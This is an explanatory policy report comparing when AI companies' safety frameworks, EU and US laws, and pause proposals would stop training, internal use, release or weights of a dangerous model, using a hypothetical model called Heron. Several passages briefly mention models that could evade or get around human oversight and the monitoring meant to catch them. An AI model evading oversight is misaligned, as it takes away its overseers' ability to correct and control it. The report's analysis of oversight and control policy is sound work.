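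Many dangerous models would never trigger Meta's rule on training, which applies only at the Critical level. The High level covers models that could contribute to a catastrophe once deployed, and it restricts only deployment. To reach Critical, a model usually has to be dangerous while still under development, for instance because someone might steal it, though it can also qualify if deploying it would make a catastrophe possible and Meta can't prevent that.

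Google DeepMind's framework contains no promise to pause anything. It lists the conditions under which a model poses an acceptable risk for "further development or deployment". A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a threshold of severe danger, needs secure weights and "deployment mitigations" such as monitoring and jailbreak detection. For misuse dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, the framework requires the deployment mitigations only for external release. Inadequate security is therefore the only thing that could stop training, and Google DeepMind decides how much security is adequate.

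Amazon promises only that it "will not deploy the model" until it has added appropriate safeguards. It tests models during training, and the testers must tell senior executives about any model that crosses a threshold, but its framework doesn't require those executives to stop training.

Suppose Heron's developer discovers halfway through training that Heron could help amateurs make a biological weapon. The weights are secure, but the filters meant to block dangerous requests don't work yet. Under Amazon's or Google DeepMind's framework, the developer could finish the run and let its staff use Heron, as long as it didn't release the model. Meta's framework would also let training continue unless the danger reached the Critical level. Microsoft's would require a pause if the developer concluded that it couldn't make the filters good enough, but probably not while it was still working on them.

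### Use by the company's own staff

Google DeepMind and Meta both define deployment to include internal deployment. Their frameworks are clearer on this than Microsoft's, which never defines deployment. Microsoft refers at one point to models it has "developed, used, and deployed", which suggests that use by its staff may not count as deployment.

Meta's definition doesn't settle every case, because Meta says some requirements don't apply to every kind of deployment. For example, its rule for High models in biology and chemistry mentions only external deployment, so staff might be able to use a model that Meta considered too dangerous for customers.

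Google DeepMind has stricter rules for models that speed up AI research, requiring safeguards before "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to automate research or build the company's security systems. Less risky uses can continue without these safeguards.

The first of Google DeepMind's two thresholds for AI research may come too late, because a model reaches it only once the company has used the model to accelerate AI development well beyond historical rates. If Heron's developer had the same rule, it might not have to protect Heron's use in AI research until Heron had already helped build Heron 2. Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem by setting alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous levels. It also has a lower threshold for models that might be able to evade oversight. Once a model reaches that threshold, the company periodically assesses the risks of using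 it internally and adds safeguards if it finds the risks unacceptable.

Amazon's framework has a larger gap because its stop clause concerns deployment, which may not cover internal use. One of its thresholds describes a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous new models. Amazon could use such a model for that purpose without releasing it. Amazon's own summary says that a model over a threshold will not be "publicly deployed" without safeguards, which supports the narrower reading of "deployment".

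### Holding back a release

All four companies promise not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are good enough, but they differ in how much they disclose about that standard. Microsoft requires the remaining risk to be low or medium. Amazon says safeguards would succeed if, for example, they prevented malicious users from reliably getting at the dangerous ability.

As an illustration, Meta says it would expect a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes questions relevant to biological weapons. The threshold falls to 40% when testers use a typical set of known methods for getting past safeguards, so a model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60% of those requests. Meta says it may demand more of highly capable models. Its figures give outsiders a standard to criticise, which OpenAI didn't provide when it judged Astra's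 safeguards sufficient.

Meta also has a rule for models whose danger is still uncertain. In cybersecurity, it first measures how often a model solves simple hacking challenges within ten attempts. If the result reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the model High and delays the planned deployment until it has completed harder tests. A model can reach 75% even if it fails most attempts. If attempts are independent, a 13% chance of success on each one gives about a 75% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰).

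Google DeepMind may give a model to a small number of trusted testers without first running its usual full tests, provided that its internal reviewers consider the remaining risk acceptable, so "external deployment" doesn't always trigger the same checks. Other developers have made similar limited releases.

### Security levels that allow exceptions

Google DeepMind bases its security levels on RAND's scale. It recommends them for the whole industry but does not commit to reaching them itself. For models that cross its misuse thresholds, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of the company's AI research teams at a similar cost.

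Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than recommended if it considers the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A model's security could therefore fall short of the recommended level without Google DeepMind having to stop anything.

The company says it keeps some security levels low because strong security slows research. It acknowledges that a state might want to steal a model that could help with major cyberattacks, but argues that society could adapt and automated defences could limit the damage. This argument is weaker for a newly stolen model than for one that defenders have had months to prepare for.

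Meta's wording is stricter for its less dangerous models. At High, Meta must begin tightening access to the weights and protecting them from theft. At Critical, it must prevent theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". If proper security for Heron meant a three-month delay, a developer with this rule might argue that the delay made it commercially impracticable.

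In its framework, Meta also expects the security needed for some Critical models to include strict limits on who can access the weights, which it calls "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Such limits would stop most training even without a separate rule to halt development, because developing a model requires too many people to work with it.

Microsoft requires protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats for models rated High, and its strongest protection for those rated Critical, though it acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out how to secure models at that level. Its example measures for High models include limiting who can access the most capable models' weights, with an exception for core research. The people most likely to use Heron to build Heron 2 might therefore keep their access.

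None of the four stop clauses requires the company to freeze or delete a dangerous model's weights.

### How a rival's model can relax the rules

Under these frameworks, a rival's model can affect both whether a company decides its own model has crossed a threshold and what it decides to do next.

Amazon measures how much help its model gives beyond publicly available research and tools. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, Amazon could argue that its own adds little and so doesn't cross the threshold. Microsoft also considers how much more help its model would give than existing tools, including models whose weights are already public.

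Google DeepMind sets its misuse thresholds by comparing its models with a world that has no generative AI, so a rival's release can't move one of its models back below a threshold. But the company does consider rivals' models when deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient. It reasons that if a similar model is already available with few protections, releasing its own would probably add little risk.

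Meta's list includes only catastrophes that people couldn't cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. A danger would therefore stay on the list even if a rival's chatbot already posed it.

Comparing a model with its rivals makes sense for a single release, but the risks from several releases can add up. Suppose attackers have a 60% chance of getting dangerous help from a rival's model and would have a 30% chance with Heron. If the chances are independent, releasing Heron raises their chance of getting help from at least one model to 72%, an increase of 12 percentage points. If a third company then released a model with the same safeguards as Heron, it would add about eight more. Each company could call its own contribution small, even though the two releases together raised the chance from 60% to about 80%.

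The calculation also changes if the first rival withdraws its model. If there has been no third release, Heron alone would then give attackers a 30% chance of getting help, instead of adding 12 percentage points to an existing danger. A developer that relied on the comparison should therefore reconsider its own release. Google DeepMind says it may update its assessments after release, but it has no specific rule for this case.

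### What the published comparisons check

METR's December 2025 count lists conditions for halting development at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft but not at Amazon or xAI, which supports much of this reading. METR began this work in August 2024 by identifying elements common to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Common Elements* (March 2025) looked for the same elements in nine later policies.

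This method shows whether a policy contains a condition but not how strict the condition is. It puts Microsoft's promise to pause in the same category as Google DeepMind's framework, where only inadequate security could stop development. It might also miss the effect of Meta's revision, since the old and new versions both restrict the development of Critical models.

xAI isn't in the table above because METR examined its *Risk Management Framework*, which the company has since replaced. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, covers risks from "development, deployment, and release". That wording suggests that xAI sees deployment and release as different things, but a statement of scope doesn't oblige it to stop any of them. Another version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), followed on 30 June and includes cyberattacks, loss of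 control and harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses. METR's finding about the older policy may no longer apply.

None of the twelve policies METR examined came from a Chinese company, although Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments. METR's count therefore can't show how far Chinese developers have written those commitments into their own policies.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the April version of the framework an improvement, especially its new lower thresholds and stronger security level. But it finds the governance section thin and objects that the company still judges for itself whether it has met its conditions, with little outside accountability. This matters most for training, where whether work can continue depends on the company's assessment of its own security.

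The thresholds can also be hard to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a scorecard of AI companies, noted that Anthropic shared its list of specific weapons-related abilities with only a few organisations. Meta similarly withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios and the abilities each one requires. Publishing these details might help an attacker, but without them outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has reached the level at which Meta promised to stop.

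## What laws and pause proposals would stop

Companies can't rewrite laws as they can their own safety frameworks. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on advanced AI models, and the EU's lets a regulator have a model taken off the market. None of the three expressly lets anyone order a developer to stop training. The table compares them with the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

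| Law or code | Training | Internal use | Release | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power to stop it | Disputed | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Developers must protect the riskiest models from theft |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Stops while the risk is unacceptable | Stops while the risk is unacceptable | Stops while the risk is unacceptable | Secured until published or deleted |
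| California's SB 53 | Only as the company's own framework promises | As for training, with regular risk summaries to the state | As for training, with a public report | The framework must cover theft of unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer must be able to stop it | Forbidden at unreasonable risk, except for training and testing | Forbidden at unreasonable risk | Secured; a shutdown leaves the files in place |

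### Taking a model off the European market

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

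The Commission can therefore find out about Heron while it is still in training, but its powers mostly concern the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, or add safeguards if an official evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting a product back from those who already have it or disabling it.

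A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Before making a request, the EU's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers suitable safeguards, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. This process is likely to be slower than the American export controls of June 2026, which took Fable 5 offline immediately.

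Article 93 doesn't mention pausing a training run or deleting weights. The Commission might argue that a pause is a safeguard it can request. A developer could reply that the article lists the kinds of halt lawmakers intended, all of which concern the market.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Act is harder to apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Apollo Research interprets this exemption as covering both pre-training and post-training. But if the company intends to sell Heron, some duties apply during its development, because developers must manage systemic risk over the model's whole life.

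It is unclear whether the Act covers use by the company's own staff. A general-purpose model normally comes under the Act when its developer places it on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which cites recital 97, a model also counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others, they don't affect people's rights, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Heron would pose systemic risk, so its developer couldn't rely on this exception.

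Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines other arguments the developer could make. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it "for own use in the Union", which he thinks can cover a company that makes a system available to its own staff. But if all the staff who use Heron work in California, the company could deny that the system is used in the Union. Pistillo also considers a separate rule that applies the Act when people in the Union use a system's output.

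A further exception covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads "solely" strictly. A company that also used Heron to draft contracts, or that had always meant to sell it, would struggle to qualify. A company that built a model only to help design its successors would have a better case. The exception could therefore cover the kind of internal use that most worries people who fear runaway AI development.

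Even if the Act covered a model that was never put on the market, the Commission couldn't withdraw it from the market and would have to request safeguards instead.

### The Code of Practice and the decision to proceed

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has a broader stop clause than the Act. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The clause also applies if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. OpenAI's halt clause is much less clear about whether foreseen risks would trigger it.

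When the risk is too high, the company must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. The Code lists keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it, then adding safeguards and reassessing the risk. It doesn't list pausing a training run, though the ban on proceeding with development would seem to require a pause. The Code has no explicit exemption for safety work, but one of its example safeguards is fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, so some training must be allowed during the stop.

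The company decides how much risk is acceptable. It has to define measurable levels of risk, explain them, and leave a safety margin in case its tests understate what the model can do or its safeguards fail. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of this framework. But the company doesn't have to submit its full report on a model, including its reasons for proceeding, until the model is about to go on the market. By then, Heron's training could have been over for months. The report must describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, so the Office would learn that the company had used Heron to develop Heron 2, though perhaps too late to influence that work.

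The Code requires companies to protect a model's weights until they publish them or securely delete them. A company is exempt if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Signing is optional, and a developer may comply with the Act in other ways. Meta declined to sign in July 2025.

### California and New York ask for disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. It doesn't ban companies from training, using or releasing a dangerous model, but if a company promises a halt in its framework, breaking that promise can breach the law. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

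California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. This excludes use by the developer's own staff, which the law covers separately. As Pistillo notes, large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Their frameworks must address the possibility that a model will get around human oversight, and explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. Developers must also send summaries of these internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Even if a summary shows that a model is dangerous, SB 53 gives the office no power to make anyone shut it down.

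The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Heron's developer spends that much on computing in five hours, running 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each, so a long pause would cost it more than the fine. A public lawsuit might hurt it more than the fine by driving away customers and staff.

A company can also avoid tying its real policy to the law. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A pledge that appears only in the latter is harder to enforce.

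The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined "deploy" to include using the model, with exceptions for training and testing, so the ban would have covered internal use as well as release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments replaced the ban with duties close to those in California's law. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a state office to oversee developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

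### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as ending the model's training and shutting down the model and all its derivatives, except any the developer did not control.

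A shutdown of Heron would have stopped the training run, staff use, customers' access and fine-tuned versions of the model, which is more than most stop clauses cover. The bill counted only copies of a model, modified or not, as derivatives. A model distilled from Heron isn't a copy, so the shutdown probably wouldn't have covered it. Heron's files would also have stayed on disk, because the bill defined a shutdown as stopping operation and didn't mention deletion. The requirement covered only what the developer controls, as a concession to companies that publish their weights and can't shut down other people's copies.

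SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down their models and to describe when they would do so, but it didn't set the conditions for a shutdown. It also required them to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill barred its developer from releasing it or using it for anything except training, testing and legal compliance. If Heron had posed such a risk, its developer could have kept training it but couldn't have used it to write code for Heron 2.

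Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology without binding rules. He then wrote SB 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban.

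### The six-month pause of 2023

Campaigners, researchers and the companies themselves have proposed stops that go further than these laws:

| Proposal | What would stop | What could continue | Weights that already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Release and use; smaller models; safety work | Untouched |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, November 2025 | Training above fixed amounts of computation; research towards superintelligence | Smaller runs; current safe applications | Usable, with a limit on further training |
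| Pachocki, 22 November 2026 | Training past a shared limit | Work on models within the limit | No rule |
| Amodei, 30 November 2026 | Any training, internal use or release that a regulator blocks; for 60 to 90 days, use of a much stronger model to build its successor | Smaller companies' work; safety work during the wait | No power to freeze or delete them |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | Progress past each shared threshold until safeguards are shown to work | Work below the threshold | No rule |

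The oldest and best-known of these proposals is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published it a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it.

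Of the four acts, the letter covers only training. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, and its staff could have kept using it. The signatories said they weren't asking for a pause in AI development generally, and they wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer and easier to understand. They didn't specify how to measure whether a model was "more powerful" than GPT-4, which matters because OpenAI could have kept improving GPT-4 through post-training.

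Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, argued that only governments could realistically make every team stop, and that it would be bad policy for them to intervene. The letter had already called for governments to impose a pause if the key developers didn't quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. It also cited technologies that societies had chosen to hold back, such as human cloning. No leading developer announced the pause and no government ordered it, so Ng was right about what would happen, though that doesn't settle whether governments should have intervened.

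Another weakness of a short pause is that companies can keep buying chips. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months, so the first training run after a six-month pause can be twice as large as the one it replaced.

### A treaty that counts operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 to prevent the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the world knows how to build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³, and would monitor somewhat smaller runs.

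These limits are very low by current standards. If each of the 100,000 processors that Heron's developer uses performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would reach the training limit in about seven hours and the post-training limit in 42 minutes. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the draft's training limit.

The post-training limit would restrict improvements to existing models, which the 2023 letter did not cover. Any rule like this has to count successive rounds of training on the same weights together. Otherwise, a company could stay under the limit by splitting one large run into ten small ones.

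MIRI's draft is meant to preserve access to current, safe applications. Companies could keep running existing models, and the training limits wouldn't require them to delete any weights. The draft would therefore leave today's dangers of misuse mostly unchanged. MIRI is concerned about much stronger models, and it would accept existing models as long as nobody used them to develop more powerful ones.

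One objection is that better methods would erode the limits. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a training run within the limit could match GPT-4 in under three years, and later runs would do better still. MIRI proposes banning some research as well, including work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer. This follows from the treaty's aim but makes the treaty far more intrusive, since governments would have to police research as well as large data centers. MIRI concedes that new methods could still weaken the agreement.

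The more immediate objection is that no government has shown signs of signing a treaty like MIRI's draft. MIRI acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist yet and offers the draft as a guide for research and policy. Having a draft ready before a crisis could save time, but it doesn't make negotiations more likely to succeed.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with a similar aim in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* (2026). Amodei argues against stopping on the grounds that authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first and that AI can be both beneficial and safe. His argument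 applies to this bill as much as to the treaty. Sanders replies that people racing towards a cliff should brake instead of easing off the accelerator.

### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei wants to ease off, with a regulator able to brake. His September essay asked for time for safety work to catch up, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he explicitly distinguished this from halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. His essay of 30 November turned the idea into five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa su próximo modelo* sets out:

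- Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's.
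- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help develop the next frontier models.
- Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei's proposed regulator could therefore stop training, internal use and release. No law now in force allows a regulator to stop all three. Companies would also have to assess their security, but Diario TI's account includes no power to freeze or delete a trained model's weights. If a regulator blocked every use of Heron, the developer would still have to guard the weights.

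The law would apply only to frontier companies. Safety work would be exempt from the wait, as it is from Anthropic's own 14-day version, and an expert agency could lengthen the wait. The law's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "much more capable". If it compared each model only with the one before, a company could avoid the wait by taking small steps. Eight successive 10% improvements would more than double a score (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait would prevent this.

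Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation. He would leave an agency such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set the thresholds, and his essay proposes no values for them. A capability threshold would cover a small, efficient model that a computation limit would miss, but only if someone could measure the capability correctly. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, think scientists and regulators don't know how to determine a model's potential dangers reliably, Common Dreams reports. They think decisions about individual models would therefore give companies a "stamp of approval" to continue dangerously.

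This is the most serious objection to the plan, because if it is right, the regulator would often fail to use its powers when it should. Amodei's proposals partly answer it. Evaluators inside the company could watch how it trains and guards its models, which reveals more than a test of the finished product. A law could also put the burden of proof on the company, so that doubt about a model's danger would stop the work. Neither change would help if the evaluators and the company made the same mistake. thezvi also thinks a company could easily game the written risk assessments.

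Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, finds the waiting periods too short and argues that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". An agency could extend the wait beyond 90 days, but Yoon has a point that the initial period is short, because a company can keep using its previous model in the meantime, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He points out that the one federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws. It would also have let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his principles a top priority, and he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. To test this, Bullock suggests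 that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic state publicly whether it supports it.

### Limits based on perplexity

The limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed on 22 November would be easier to measure, because they would depend partly on perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that did come next. If the model gave one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 (the square root of 1/16) and the perplexity is 4. This means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

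Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, so a perplexity of 4 becomes a log-perplexity of about 1.39. Lower scores are better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) relays the scores that OpenAI published, which come from a set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Microsoft then measured one of its models on the same data, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports. The last two columns convert the scores:

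| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

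Pachocki proposes that developers commit to staying within a common limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. According to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that progress might then be too fast for safety work to keep up.

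A limit on a model's score on text held out of training would mainly restrict pre-training. Engineers can track that score throughout a run and stop just before it reaches the limit, whereas they often can't test for dangerous abilities until later training. The limit wouldn't directly stop internal use or release of a model that stayed within it.

A limit on perplexity also wouldn't stop post-training, the gap that Anthropic's Kaplan pointed out. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had about the same perplexity by OpenAI's own scores. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could therefore have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made up to late 2025. Pachocki would still use perplexity, alongside other measurements, because he thinks better prediction tends to bring entirely new abilities, Mint's *Explained* reports. A METR staff member,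 writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity a much better basis for limits than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. thezvi isn't convinced that lower perplexity caused the leap in mathematics, since everything else about the models was improving too.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because they often divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but one company's tokens average four characters and the other's five. If the first model scores 0.8 per token, the second scores 1.0, because each of its tokens contains a quarter more text. Under a shared limit of 0.9, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue. Scoring per character instead removes this difference (0.8 / 4 = 1.0 / 5), and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested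 a measure of this kind. Companies would still need to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. Microsoft could make its comparison because OpenAI gave it access to the test data and the two companies divide text in the same way.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI's post of 30 November proposed limits, again without a date, on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that people could monitor the model well enough. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the post, notes that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

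Until someone settles both, the proposal can't stop anything. OpenAI argues for starting anyway because a careful company falls behind if it holds back alone. Developers therefore need to agree on common rules, and publishing OpenAI's scores gives them something to discuss. Microsoft's decision to publish its own scores is a small sign that this can work, though a company gives up much less by publishing a score than by stopping development when it reaches one.

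Any agreement would also need a rule for weights already past the limit. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. If developers set the first limit between those two models, OpenAI would already have crossed it. A promise not to cross the limit wouldn't settle whether OpenAI could keep training the internal model, use it for research or sell it.

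## Checking from outside that work has stopped

A developer that stops at a shared limit loses ground if its competitors only claim to have stopped. Rivals and regulators therefore want to check, and some halts are much easier to check than others:

| Act | What outsiders can see for themselves | What they would need to be sure |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold or withdraw a general release | Nearly everything, because anyone can try to use the model | Nothing more |
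| Limit a release to selected partners | Only what the company or its partners disclose | Customer lists and access logs |
| Delay or pause a large pre-training run | Chips, power use and cloud contracts, but not what the chips are doing | Records of the work each chip did |
| Pause RL or small training runs | Almost nothing | Detailed job records and someone able to interpret them |
| Restrict internal use | Almost nothing | Logs of who ran the model and for what purpose |
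| Freeze the weights | Nothing | Inspection of the storage and of whoever holds the keys |
| Delete the weights | Nothing | Proof that no copy exists anywhere |

A large pre-training run is hard to hide completely, since 100,000 processors might draw 150 megawatts. But a power meter shows only that the chips are busy. If Heron's developer delays a run and reassigns the processors to customers or smaller experiments, its electricity bill barely changes. RL is even harder to identify because much of it consists of running copies of a model, which the company also does to serve customers and staff.

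Releases are a poor guide to the work behind them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

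An inspector can check frozen weights by calculating a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters it. Matching fingerprints a year apart are strong evidence that nobody has trained that copy further, but someone could still have run it or copied it. To check that weights have been deleted, the inspector can fill the disk with random data and ask for all of it back. If the disk returns everything, it has no room left for the old file. This test covers only that disk, and a copy of the weights could be on another.

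### The evidence for Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to move pre-training from November to January is hard to verify, because an outsider would have to confirm that pre-training didn't start before January. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic is the only source for both dates.

The best public evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, which disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among about 94 pages of risk factors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company over a false statement of an important fact in such a filing without proving that it meant to deceive them. Tech Trenches accepts that this legal risk makes it likely that Anthropic did delay something.

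The risk of a lawsuit deters a company from hiding a delay more than from inventing one. If Anthropic had concealed a delay, its next product would have arrived late and shareholders could have lost money. If it had announced a delay but secretly started on time, the product would have arrived earlier than announced, and shareholders would have had little to complain about unless the truth came out and the share price fell. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, could still act without showing that investors had lost anything, but it would first have to discover the deception.

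The prospectus is also better evidence that the delay happened than of its dates, since its phrase "more than a month" could mean five weeks or five months. Anthropic gave the months in Amodei's essay, published after the company's shares had begun trading. Investors can also bring a fraud claim against the chief executive of a listed company over a misleading essay, but they would have to show that he knew it was misleading or was reckless about it.

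News reports made the timing harder to follow. A news agency report carried by NDTV begins by saying that Anthropic "paused training" for more than a month, which suggests that a run had started and that the pause was already over, but its next sentence describes a delay to pre-training. If the run was due to start in November, the delay had not yet begun when Anthropic filed the prospectus in October.

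The company's spending isn't conclusive evidence either. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements, most of which it can't cancel. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft much of that "regardless of actual usage", so its bills could look the same whether or not the run had started. The cloud companies might be able to recognise a large run from the traffic between their machines, but Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, so they wouldn't be fully independent.

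### Counting chips and accounting for their time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assuming that a government might put great effort into cheating. Scher and Thiergart think many of the methods would also work for domestic regulation of companies.

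A company or country would first declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately if they had physical access. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because many small sites can work together on one training run.

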